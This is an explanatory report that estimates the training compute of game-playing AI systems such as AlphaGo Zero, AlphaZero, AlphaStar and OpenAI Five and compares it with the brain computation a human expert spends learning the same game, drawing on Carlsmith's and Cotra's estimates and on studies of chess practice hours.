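# Training compute of game-playing AI compared with the computation a human expert spends learning

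## What is being compared, and in what unit?

Game-playing AI systems learn games such as Go, chess or StarCraft II, mostly by playing them an enormous number of times. The best known are DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, and OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built for the team video game Dota 2. This training takes a great deal of arithmetic, which researchers can add up. With more guesswork, they can also estimate the equivalent amount of arithmetic for the brain of a person who spends years mastering the same game. Dividing the machine's total by the person's gives a ratio, which on common assumptions is closer to one than most people would guess.

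Forecasters are interested in the ratio because it seems relevant to estimating how much computation it would take to train AI with abilities far wider than playing a game. Whether it is relevant depends on what each total includes. The human total depends on the brain's computing rate, and estimates of that rate differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### Operations, rates and totals

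This report measures both AI training and human learning in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The totals are large, so 1e15 stands for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. A graphics chip that runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of a $10,000 processor in 2020, performs about 8.6e18 FLOP in a day.

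AI researchers often quote total compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s is 1e15 FLOP/s, and a petaflop/s-day is that rate kept up for 24 hours, or about 8.6e19 FLOP. The name sounds like a rate, so people misread it. For example, iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* put AlphaGo Zero at around 1,800 petaflop/s "a day". The sensible reading is a total of 1,800 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6e23 FLOP.

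Training compute totals are estimates, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) makes them in two ways. It counts the operations for one training example and multiplies by the number of examples when a paper fully describes its neural network. Otherwise, it multiplies the number of chips by the days they ran and their top speed, usually assuming that graphics chips reached a third of that speed. Both methods work for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The direct count multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the data, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image, 2 operations per pair and a factor of 3 for the whole training step, which gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The chip method, with two graphics cards running for five and a half days, gives 0.0058. The two methods do not always agree so closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which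 is about the precision to expect on the machine side of the comparison.

### Training a system and running it

The AlexNet calculation includes a factor of 3 because training a neural network involves a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network produces an answer. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change each of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the answer. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training repeats both passes over a vast number of examples, a process Holden Karnofsky describes in *Forecasting transformative AI* as a massive amount of trial and error. Running the trained network requires only the forward pass.

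Training a model takes far more computation than running it once. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. Older comparisons between brains and computers ignored this difference. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who wrote well-known forecasts of machine intelligence in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, tried to predict when computers would match the brain's processing rate. By 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan ran at about 4e17 FLOP/s, above most of the estimates that Carlsmith found plausible for the brain, but it could not do what a brain does because nobody had the software. Training produces software that people do not know how to write by hand, so a comparison of training compute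 includes part of the difficulty that the hardware forecasts left out.

The game systems learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward signal. In a board game, the reward may be only a win or a loss at the end, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make choices that tended to precede wins more likely. A loss may result from a mistake a hundred moves earlier, so it is hard to tell from one game which moves were good, and the system needs a great many games to learn. It gets them through self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games of Go this way, and a larger version trained on 29 million. The network has to run to choose every practice move, so from here on "training compute" includes the FLOP used to play the practice games as well as the FLOP used to adjust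 the network. Counting only the adjustments can give a far lower figure.

### How much a brain computes

"Brain FLOP/s" means how many floating-point operations per second a computer would have to perform, given the right software, to do what a brain does equally well. The brain itself does not perform floating-point arithmetic. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith's summary of his own findings, explains the idea with a steel bridge. Asking how many bricks the bridge is "equivalent" to makes little sense, but an engineer could work out how many would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. Carlsmith's estimate is likewise a computing speed that would be enough, and a cleverer design might need much less.

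Carlsmith's compute budget for the brain also covers learning, since picking up new skills is one of the things a brain does. A person has no separate training phase, because the brain changes as it plays. Multiplying the brain's rate of computation by the seconds spent practicing therefore gives a total to compare with a machine's training compute.

Carlsmith used four methods and gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the signalling between brain cells. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass to other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and he assumed that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so synapses receive 1e13 to 1e15 spikes in total every second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike at each synapse, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.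 Counting by neurons gives the same range, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 1e11 neurons. The top of that range covers a model of the neuron more detailed than he expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary. He argued that learning probably fits within this range, and that slower processes, such as other kinds of chemical signal, would not add much. Several earlier writers assumed 10 or 100 spikes a second, which raises the result by a factor of at least ten.

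Carlsmith's functional method estimates the compute needed to do the job of one part of the brain, chosen because computers can already roughly do that job, and scales up to the whole brain. The part is usually the retina. Moravec put it at 1e9 calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion, but later research found that it does much more. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the retina, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. This gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain from Moravec's figure and 1e16 to 1e20 from the newer networks, so the estimates span eight orders of magnitude. A similar exercise with the visual cortex and image classifiers reaches about 3e17 at its high end, but only by using inputs that Carlsmith calls "very made-up".

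The limit method uses physics to estimate an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer at that power could perform at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. This does not quite prove that fewer FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOPs, and in theory a computer can do complicated work while erasing very few bits. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the true requirement is well below this bound.

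Finally, the communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how much information moves within it. The research group AI Impacts used this method to arrive at 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, while an estimate by the researcher Paul Christiano suggests 1e14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reported both without vetting them.

He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 1e21 FLOP/s. The range of 1e13 to 1e17 that people often quote with his name is the output of the mechanistic method, which he found plausible, and not a confidence interval around 1e15.

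### Why the figure is disputed

Estimates of the brain's computation depend on how much biological detail a simulation must keep, which neuroscientists do not know. They cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron in a living, behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs. The Open Philanthropy summary cites one estimate of 4e29 FLOP/s for simulating the brain's molecules in real time and another of 1e43 FLOP/s for following the random behaviour of single molecules. Hardly anyone thinks a simulation needs that much detail, but less extreme versions of the concern are reasonable. One group trained a deep network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and the size of that network could imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Some neurons in the owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of under ten microseconds, and the estimate would rise steeply if the rest of the brain needed such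 precision.

Other considerations suggest a lower figure. Neurons are noisy and duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. The brain also had to be made of cells, fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and it evolved without ever being redesigned from scratch. Carlsmith found these arguments stronger than those for a higher figure. He also warned that he is a philosopher by training, that the thirty-odd experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and that those who agreed to talk may have favoured low estimates.

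Later estimates still differ widely. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on how much compute a machine with human-level general ability would need, starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and arrives at a modestly lower estimate. It also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks such a machine needs very little compute, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus puts the requirement orders of magnitude above the essay's own estimate.

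None of these numbers include memory or fast connections between a computer's parts, which are often the bottleneck when people try to simulate brains. Carlsmith assumed ample amounts of both, so his figure cannot be used to determine which actual machines could do the job.

This report uses 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain from here on. This is close to the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale, and the main forecasting work in this area uses it too. Every human total scales in proportion to this value, so if the true figure is 1e13, those totals are 100 times smaller and every ratio of machine to human compute is 100 times larger.

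### Where the comparison comes from

Machine totals became easy to find in 2018, when OpenAI published its tally of the compute used to train individual AI models. OpenAI wanted to measure one of the drivers of AI progress, and chose this quantity as the one most likely to track how powerful the best models are. It found a 300,000-fold rise between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, with a doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in computing, later judged this growth rate too fast and saw signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. For the comparison with people, though, the individual entries matter more than the growth rate. The largest was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, so its training can be compared with the time human players spend practising.

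Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used computation in the brain as a yardstick for AI in general. She wrote the report, a long draft, for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had also commissioned Carlsmith's study. She asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able to afford it. She considered six hypotheses for the amount, each tied to something in biology. The largest is all the computation that animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved, which she estimated at about 1e41 FLOP.

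Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. It adds that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because it sounds like talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which means much less. Cotra had in mind something like world economic growth jumping from about 3% a year to about 30%. In her framework, a transformative model is a single trained system that would have such an effect if people ran many copies of it.

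The smallest of her six yardsticks is the lifetime anchor. This is the hypothesis that training a transformative model takes about as much compute as a human brain performs between birth and its most productive years. Cotra took that to be a billion seconds, or roughly 32 years, and the sum is short:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Cotra's unadjusted anchor is 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times her estimate for training AlphaStar. She doubted that this was the right measure and multiplied it by a thousand before using it, which is why Epoch AI's summary of her report lists about 1e27 FLOP. The unadjusted figure counts all brain activity during every second of the years it covers, including sleep, whereas the practice that makes someone an expert at one game takes up a small part of that time.

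### Two ratios

For a single skill, the comparison takes this form:

compute ratio = machine's training compute ÷ (brain FLOP/s × seconds the person spent learning)

A value above one means the machine used more computation than the person. The experience ratio instead divides the machine's hours or games of practice by the human's, regardless of how much computation went into each hour. To put machines and people on one scale, researchers convert a system's practice into subjective time, the time it would have taken at human speed.

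AlphaStar shows how far apart the two can be. By Cotra's estimates it trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of subjective experience, and OpenAI Five on about 200. Yet AlphaStar's training compute, at roughly 1e23 FLOP, was a tenth of what one brain performs in one lifetime. (Both figures use a whole life as the human measure, not the years that a professional spends on StarCraft.) Spread over 10,000 lifetimes of a billion seconds each, 1e23 FLOP comes to 1e10 FLOP for every subjective second, a hundred-thousandth of the rate assumed for the brain. The two ratios are linked by exactly this factor:

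compute ratio = experience ratio × (machine's FLOP per subjective second ÷ brain FLOP/s)

AlphaStar's compute ratio is 10,000 × 0.00001, or 0.1. A very small network can therefore play for ten thousand lifetimes and still use less computation than one brain uses in a single lifetime, so the number of years a machine practiced doesn't by itself determine the compute ratio.

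## How much computation did the game-playing systems use to learn?

Game-playing systems have used very different amounts of computation to learn. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go with roughly 1e20 FLOP, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used more than 1e23, about a thousand times as much. Most of that difference comes from how each system chose its moves while it practised.

### AlphaGo learned from people first

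In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and a game lasts roughly 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described how AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network gave a probability for each move in a position, so the program could ignore most of the 250. A value network estimated which player would win from a position, so the program did not have to follow every line of play to its end.

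DeepMind trained these networks in three stages. In the first, the policy network learned to predict human moves using 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. On positions not used in training, it predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. This stage took about three weeks on 50 graphics chips.

In the second stage, the policy network improved through reinforcement learning by playing 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. This took a day on 50 chips, and the resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people.

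In the third stage, DeepMind generated 30 million more games of self-play, took one position from each, and trained the value network on these positions for a week to predict the winner. The researchers used one position per game because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. When they had tried training on every position from the human games, the network memorised how those games ended and predicted the results of new games poorly.

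### Monte Carlo tree search

During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks through Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead that concentrates on the most promising moves. The program starts from the current position and runs many simulations, which gradually build up a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree it stores P, the probability that the policy network gave the move; N, the number of simulations that have tried it; and Q, the average result of those simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree, and at every position it takes the move with the highest value of

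Q + c × P × √(total visits to the position) ÷ (1 + N)

where c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is large at first for moves that the policy network favours, and it shrinks as simulations try them. The search therefore begins by following the network's suggestions and later relies more on the results. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program evaluates it and then updates N and Q for every move on the path that led there. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

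AlphaGo evaluated a new position in two ways and averaged the results. It ran the value network, and it played the game out to the end with a much smaller network that chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network.

In October 2015, a version of AlphaGo running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games they played the same week. In March 2016, a later version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

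### Estimating AlphaGo's training compute

Silver and colleagues gave no FLOP total for AlphaGo, but they published enough detail to try both of OpenAI's methods, counting operations and multiplying chips by time. The policy network has 13 layers, most of them with 192 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every point of the board. From the layer sizes, one forward pass takes about 2.8e9 FLOP. The first stage of training consisted of 340 million steps with 16 positions each, and the factor of 3 again covers the forward and backward passes:

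340 million × 16 × 2.8e9 × 3 = 4.6e19 FLOP

The second and third stages add about 3.5e19 if a game of self-play lasts around 200 moves, for a total of about 8e19 FLOP.

The other method estimates computation from hardware and training time. The three stages used 50 graphics chips for about 29 days. OpenAI rated the graphics chips of that period at 5e12 to 1e13 FLOP/s. Assuming they ran at a third of that speed, the chips performed 2e20 to 4e20 FLOP, excluding the computation used to generate the 30 million games. This is 2.5 to 5 times the operation count. One likely reason for the difference is that training on only 16 positions per step left the chips idle much of the time.

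When OpenAI applied both methods to the same system, the two estimates were usually closer. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, the operation count gave 22 petaflop/s-days and the chip method gave 31. AlphaGo's total is less certain, but is somewhere near 1e20 FLOP.

### AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) introduced as arguably the strongest Go player in history, started from random play and knew only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced AlphaGo's two networks with one that outputs both the move probabilities and the expected winner. They also dropped the quick games to the end, so every evaluation came from this network. The biggest change was that they put the tree search inside the training loop, which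 worked as follows:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, and it chooses the move according to how often the search visited each option.
2. The program stores each position together with the proportion of visits that each move received. When the game ends, it adds the winner.
3. The training algorithm draws random positions from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's proportions and its predicted winner comes closer to the actual one.
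4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and takes its place if it wins more than 55% of them.

The quantity that step 3 makes smaller is

(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π holds the search's proportions and p holds the network's probabilities. The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights. The loop works because a search with the network usually finds better moves than the network does without one. The network therefore always has a stronger player to imitate, and as it improves, so does the search.

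DeepMind ran this loop twice. The first run trained a network with 20 blocks of layers and about 23 million weights, and produced 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours the network played better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The second run started again from random play with a network of 40 blocks and about 46 million weights, and produced 29 million games in about 40 days.

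The AlphaGo Zero system trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Silver and colleagues inferred AlphaGo Zero's strength from these matches between programs and reported no match between it and a human champion. The 40-day system had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games.

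### Counting AlphaGo Zero's operations

The network's size and the number of games are enough for an operation count. Each main layer has 256 filters. A filter covers a 3-by-3 patch of the board and reads all 256 outputs of the layer before, and the network applies it at all 361 points. One layer therefore takes

3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 361 = 2.1e8 multiply-and-add pairs

The 20-block network has 38 such layers, plus a few small ones, so a forward pass takes about 8.1e9 pairs, or 1.62e10 FLOP. The 40-block network needs about 3.3e10. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post that estimates the price of the experiment, uses an average of 211 moves per game. With that figure, the practice games of the three-day run took

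4.9 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 1.62e10 = 2.7e22 FLOP

The same sum for the 40-day run, with 29 million games and the larger network, gives 3.3e23 FLOP.

Adjusting the network took less than 0.3% as much compute as playing the practice games. The three-day run made 700,000 adjustments with 2,048 positions each, which comes to 7e19 FLOP with the factor of 3 for the two passes. Each position in the practice games required 1,600 forward passes, but the training algorithm used it only once or twice. Counting only the adjustments was reasonable for DQN, a DeepMind system in OpenAI's 2018 tally that played Atari video games without tree search. For AlphaGo Zero, that method would give an answer about 400 times too low.

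The search is also the main reason AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than AlphaGo. For each move in self-play, AlphaGo's policy network ran a single forward pass, while AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 passes through a larger network.

The 2.7e22 and 3.3e23 figures are probably somewhat high. The researchers shortened games by letting the program resign when it had clearly lost, and simulations that reach the end of a game do not need the network. With 150 moves per game, the typical length that Silver and colleagues gave in 2016, the totals fall to 1.9e22 and 2.3e23. However, the 400-game tests add about 5% to the number of games.

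The chip method needs the number of chips, which Silver and colleagues did not publish. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* works it out from the thinking time of 0.4 seconds a move. At that speed, one machine can make 648,000 moves in three days. Since 4.9 million games contain about a billion moves, roughly 1,595 machines must have been playing at once. The post assumes that each had four tensor processing units (TPUs), which are Google's own chips for neural networks, so 6,380 chips in all. A first-generation TPU performs at most 9.2e13 operations a second, on numbers of low precision. In the notes to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the full version of its tally, the company explains that it counts every addition or multiplication as one operation whatever the precision. If these were first-generation chips running at a third of their top speed, the three-day run used

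6,380 chips × 9.2e13 FLOP/s × 259,200 seconds × 0.33 = 5e22 FLOP

This is about twice the operation count. For the 40-day run, with nearly six times as many games and twice the thinking time per move, the chip method gives about 6e23. The weak point is the assumption of four TPUs per machine. Silver and colleagues mention four only for the machine that AlphaGo Zero used in matches. A search of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds needs about 6.5e13 FLOP/s, which a single first-generation TPU could in principle supply. With one chip per machine, both chip estimates would be a quarter as large.

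### Which run does OpenAI's figure describe?

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6e23 FLOP. OpenAI published worked calculations for eleven other systems but not for AlphaGo Zero, and it did not specify which of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs the figure covers.

Judging by the operation counts, OpenAI's figure seems to be for the 40-day run. It is half the count for that run, which is within OpenAI's margin of error, but six times the count for the three-day run. Shorter games and early resignations would lower both counts, bringing the 40-day count closer to OpenAI's figure and moving the three-day count further from it. OpenAI also preferred to count operations when a paper described the network fully, as this one does.

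The chip method is inconclusive, because 1.6e23 is about three times its estimate for the short run and a little over a quarter of its estimate for the long one. Prices give some further support. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) estimates that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost in the low millions of dollars, at about 1e17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, the three-day run would have cost only about $270,000. Both of the paper's numbers come mainly from Cotra's research, though, so they may be based on OpenAI's figure.

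Epoch AI's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute is higher than OpenAI's. In the dataset that Epoch AI's founders published in 2022, AlphaGo Zero remained the largest training run of any AI system until August 2021, so it ranked above GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with 3.14e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate must therefore be at least about 3.14e23 FLOP, which is roughly double OpenAI's and agrees with the operation count for the 40-day run. A difference of this size is normal for such estimates. The reasonable range for the 40-day run is 1.6e23 to 3.3e23 FLOP.

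Both ends of that range include training after AlphaGo Zero had reached the level of a human champion. The three-day run passed AlphaGo Lee about halfway through, after some 2.5 million games by Carey's reading of the published chart. The operation count up to that point is only about 1.3e22 FLOP, a twelfth of OpenAI's figure. A comparison with a top professional could fairly use this smaller number. The rest of the compute made the system, already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, much stronger.

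Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also came from computation during matches, which training totals don't include. Without search, the 40-block network had an Elo rating of 3,055. This was just below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, and more than 2,000 points below the same network with search.

### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero's method had a few features specific to Go, such as using rotated and mirrored boards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented a more general version, AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained separately on chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. A fuller account followed in 2018. AlphaZero's training loop is almost the same as AlphaGo Zero's, but it runs 800 simulations per move instead of 1,600, allows for draws, and always plays its practice games with the newest network, without the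 400-game test.

DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the practice games. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, and produced about 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 140 million of Go. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the chess system needed

5,000 chips × 9.2e13 FLOP/s × 32,400 seconds × 0.33 = 5e21 FLOP

and the Go system needed 1.7e23. Counting operations for Go gives 3.8e23 if games again last 211 moves, which would mean that the chips ran at about three-quarters of their top speed. At that speed, the chess total would be about 1e22.

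Learning Go therefore took perhaps 35 times as much computation as learning chess, even though the same method learned both. Part of the reason is that the network applies its filters at 361 points in Go but only 64 squares in chess, so each evaluation in Go takes about six times as much computation. DeepMind also trained the Go system on three times as many games.

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against the best programs rather than people, since chess programs had been stronger than human champions for years. In chess it beat Stockfish, the leading program of the time. VentureBeat reported that it won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 world champion program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

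### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played video games. Unlike in board games, players act continuously and at the same time, see only part of the map, and make thousands of small decisions per match. Both systems chose each action directly with a neural network, without a tree search, so an hour of play took far less computation than an hour of AlphaGo Zero's practice.

AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II, a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and commands it in real time, using one of three "races" with different units. Its network first learned to imitate human players from recorded matches. DeepMind then improved it through reinforcement learning in a "league" of systems that played against one another. Ordinary self-play can cycle among strategies in StarCraft II, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats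 the first. The league had 12 separately trained players, called agents. Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat all the others. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The league also kept earlier versions of its agents as opponents, so that newer ones would still be able to beat old strategies.

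Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs. These chips come on boards of four, and a board has a top speed of 4.2e14 FLOP/s. If each of the 32 units was a full board, the league used

12 agents × 32 boards × 4.2e14 FLOP/s × 44 days × 0.33 = 2e23 FLOP

If they were single chips, the total would be 5e22. Cotra's estimate of about 1e23 lies between the two. All of these totals cover the whole league. Counting only the three main agents would divide the totals by four, but it would be misleading because those agents learned by playing against the exploiters.

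An early version of AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. The final version reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's public servers, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The best professionals were still stronger than AlphaStar, so it reached a lower level than AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero. Thousands of simulated matches ran on ordinary processors, with the network playing mostly against its newest version and sometimes against older ones. The training algorithm adjusted the network to earn more reward, which came from winning and from smaller achievements such as collecting gold. These intermediate rewards made it easier to tell which actions had helped. Training continued for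 about ten months, and whenever the game or the network's design changed, OpenAI carried over the existing weights instead of starting again. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in a match that allowed only a limited selection of the game's heroes.

OpenAI's 2018 tally does not cover OpenAI Five, though it includes an earlier system that played one-on-one Dota 2. OpenAI Five's training took between 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP, and the exact total depends on which computers one counts. Counting only the chips that adjusted the network would leave out the forward passes that chose the actions and the processors that ran the game. Omitting the forward passes matters much less here than for AlphaGo Zero. If the training algorithm used each moment of play once, choosing the action would take one forward pass and learning from it would take the equivalent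 of three, so the count would miss about a quarter of the network's computation.

### What a single-run figure leaves out

Each of these totals covers the training run that produced the final system, but developers do a good deal of training before that. Silver and colleagues used a network from a preliminary run to choose the settings of AlphaGo Zero's tree search, then tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. They also trained four networks on games from an earlier run to compare network designs. The 1.6e23 FLOP total includes none of this work. The totals also leave out failed runs, which papers rarely describe.

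Computing costs give a rough idea of the size of this omission. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that, at the public rental price in March 2018, the TPUs would have cost about $3 million for the three-day run and about $35 million for the 40-day run. Carey assumed that computing cost Google about a tenth of what it charged the public, which makes the final run about $3 million. He put the whole experiment, including earlier trials, at $3 million to $10 million. On those figures, developing AlphaGo Zero may have used up to about three times the compute of its final run, but this is a guess based on prices and excludes the years of research on earlier versions of AlphaGo.

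AlphaGo's total also leaves out the learning done by the people it imitated. Its first stage used 160,000 games by strong human players, who had spent years acquiring their skill. AlphaStar likewise began with human matches. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five did not copy human games, so their totals are easier to compare with a person's practice.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has no comparable training total. It chose its moves by examining thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did against Fan Hui. It judged each position with a formula that people had written by hand, whereas AlphaGo's networks learned to judge positions from games. Deep Blue's computation therefore happened mostly during its matches, and its engineers and chess advisers did the learning. OpenAI left similar hand-written systems, known as expert systems,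 out of its tally because it measured only training compute. Deep Blue's match computation can be compared with the thinking a grandmaster does during a game, but not with the years a grandmaster spends learning.

The table gives estimates for each system. The amounts of play for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are Cotra's estimates, in lifetimes of a billion seconds. OpenAI reported about 45,000 years of Dota 2 play for OpenAI Five, or roughly 7,000 lifetimes if each of the five heroes counts separately.

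| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Amount of play | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (version that played Fan Hui) | 2015 | 1e20 to 4e20 | 160,000 human games, then about 31 million games of self-play | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 2017 | 2e22 to 5e22 | 4.9 million games | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 2017 | 1.6e23 to 3.3e23 | 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
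| AlphaZero, chess | 2018 | 5e21 to 1e22 | 44 million games | Beat Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, Go | 2018 | 1.7e23 to 3.8e23 | 140 million games | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 5e22 to 2e23 | About 200 lifetimes | Above 99.8% of active players |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 1e22 to 1e23 | About 10,000 lifetimes | Beat OG 2–0 |

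## How much computation does a human expert spend learning the same game?

A human expert's total is the number of seconds spent practising multiplied by the brain's computing rate. The usual round number for the practice is 10,000 hours, and at 1e15 FLOP/s that gives

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s = 3.6e22 FLOP

One hour of practice therefore takes 3.6e18 FLOP, and multiplying by this figure converts any estimate of practice hours to FLOP. Estimates for chess players, Go apprentices and professional video gamers mostly lie within a factor of four of 10,000 hours. It is harder to decide whether the total for a Go professional should also include learning to see and speak as a child, the computation behind their teachers and books, and the practice of the hundreds of trainees they outplayed, who put in similar hours. These choices change the answer by far more than the estimate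 of hours does.

### Practice hours in chess

In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours playing or studying, and a strong club player 1,000 to 5,000. Twenty years later, Anders Ericsson and colleagues argued that most of the differences between performers are explained by the amount of "deliberate practice", meaning demanding exercises done to improve, and that inborn talent matters little. The writer Malcolm Gladwell popularised the idea as the "10,000 h rule" (Campitelli, 2015, *Answering research questions without calculating the mean*).

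Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, tested the number on 104 Argentinian players, who ranged from weak amateurs to grandmasters. They asked the players how many hours a week they had practised, alone and with others, in each year since starting, then multiplied the answers by 52 and added up the years. They used old rating lists to find when players first reached master level (2,200 Elo points). The 34 players with both kinds of data needed 11,053 hours on average, or 4.0e22 FLOP.

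The fastest player to become a master took 3,016 hours of practice (1.1e22 FLOP) and the slowest took 23,608 (8.5e22 FLOP). Others had practised for more than 25,000 hours and still weren't masters. In *Deliberate practice*, a later review of chess studies, Campitelli and Gobet put the minimum for reaching master level at about 3,000 hours. Another group re-analysed the Argentinian data and found that masters had practised for 10,530 hours on average, but more than 10% of them had practised for under 2,500. The two analyses must have counted practice or mastery differently.

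The compute estimate should use the 34 masters' average total of 11,053 hours, including tournament games and practice with others. The brain works during a tournament game as well as during an exercise, and AlphaGo Zero's training compute consists almost entirely of playing games. Psychologists disagree about whether tournament games and practice with others count as deliberate practice, which matters for Ericsson's theory because the masters spent only 4,325 hours studying alone, on average, and 6,727 with other people.

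The players recalled these hours from memory, and multiplying by 52 assumes that they practiced every week of the year. The hours are also for masters, who are several hundred rating points weaker than the best players. The ten international masters in the sample, one level below grandmaster, reported an average of about 27,900 hours, or 1.0e23 FLOP, including practice after they earned their titles. None of the three grandmasters answered these questions.

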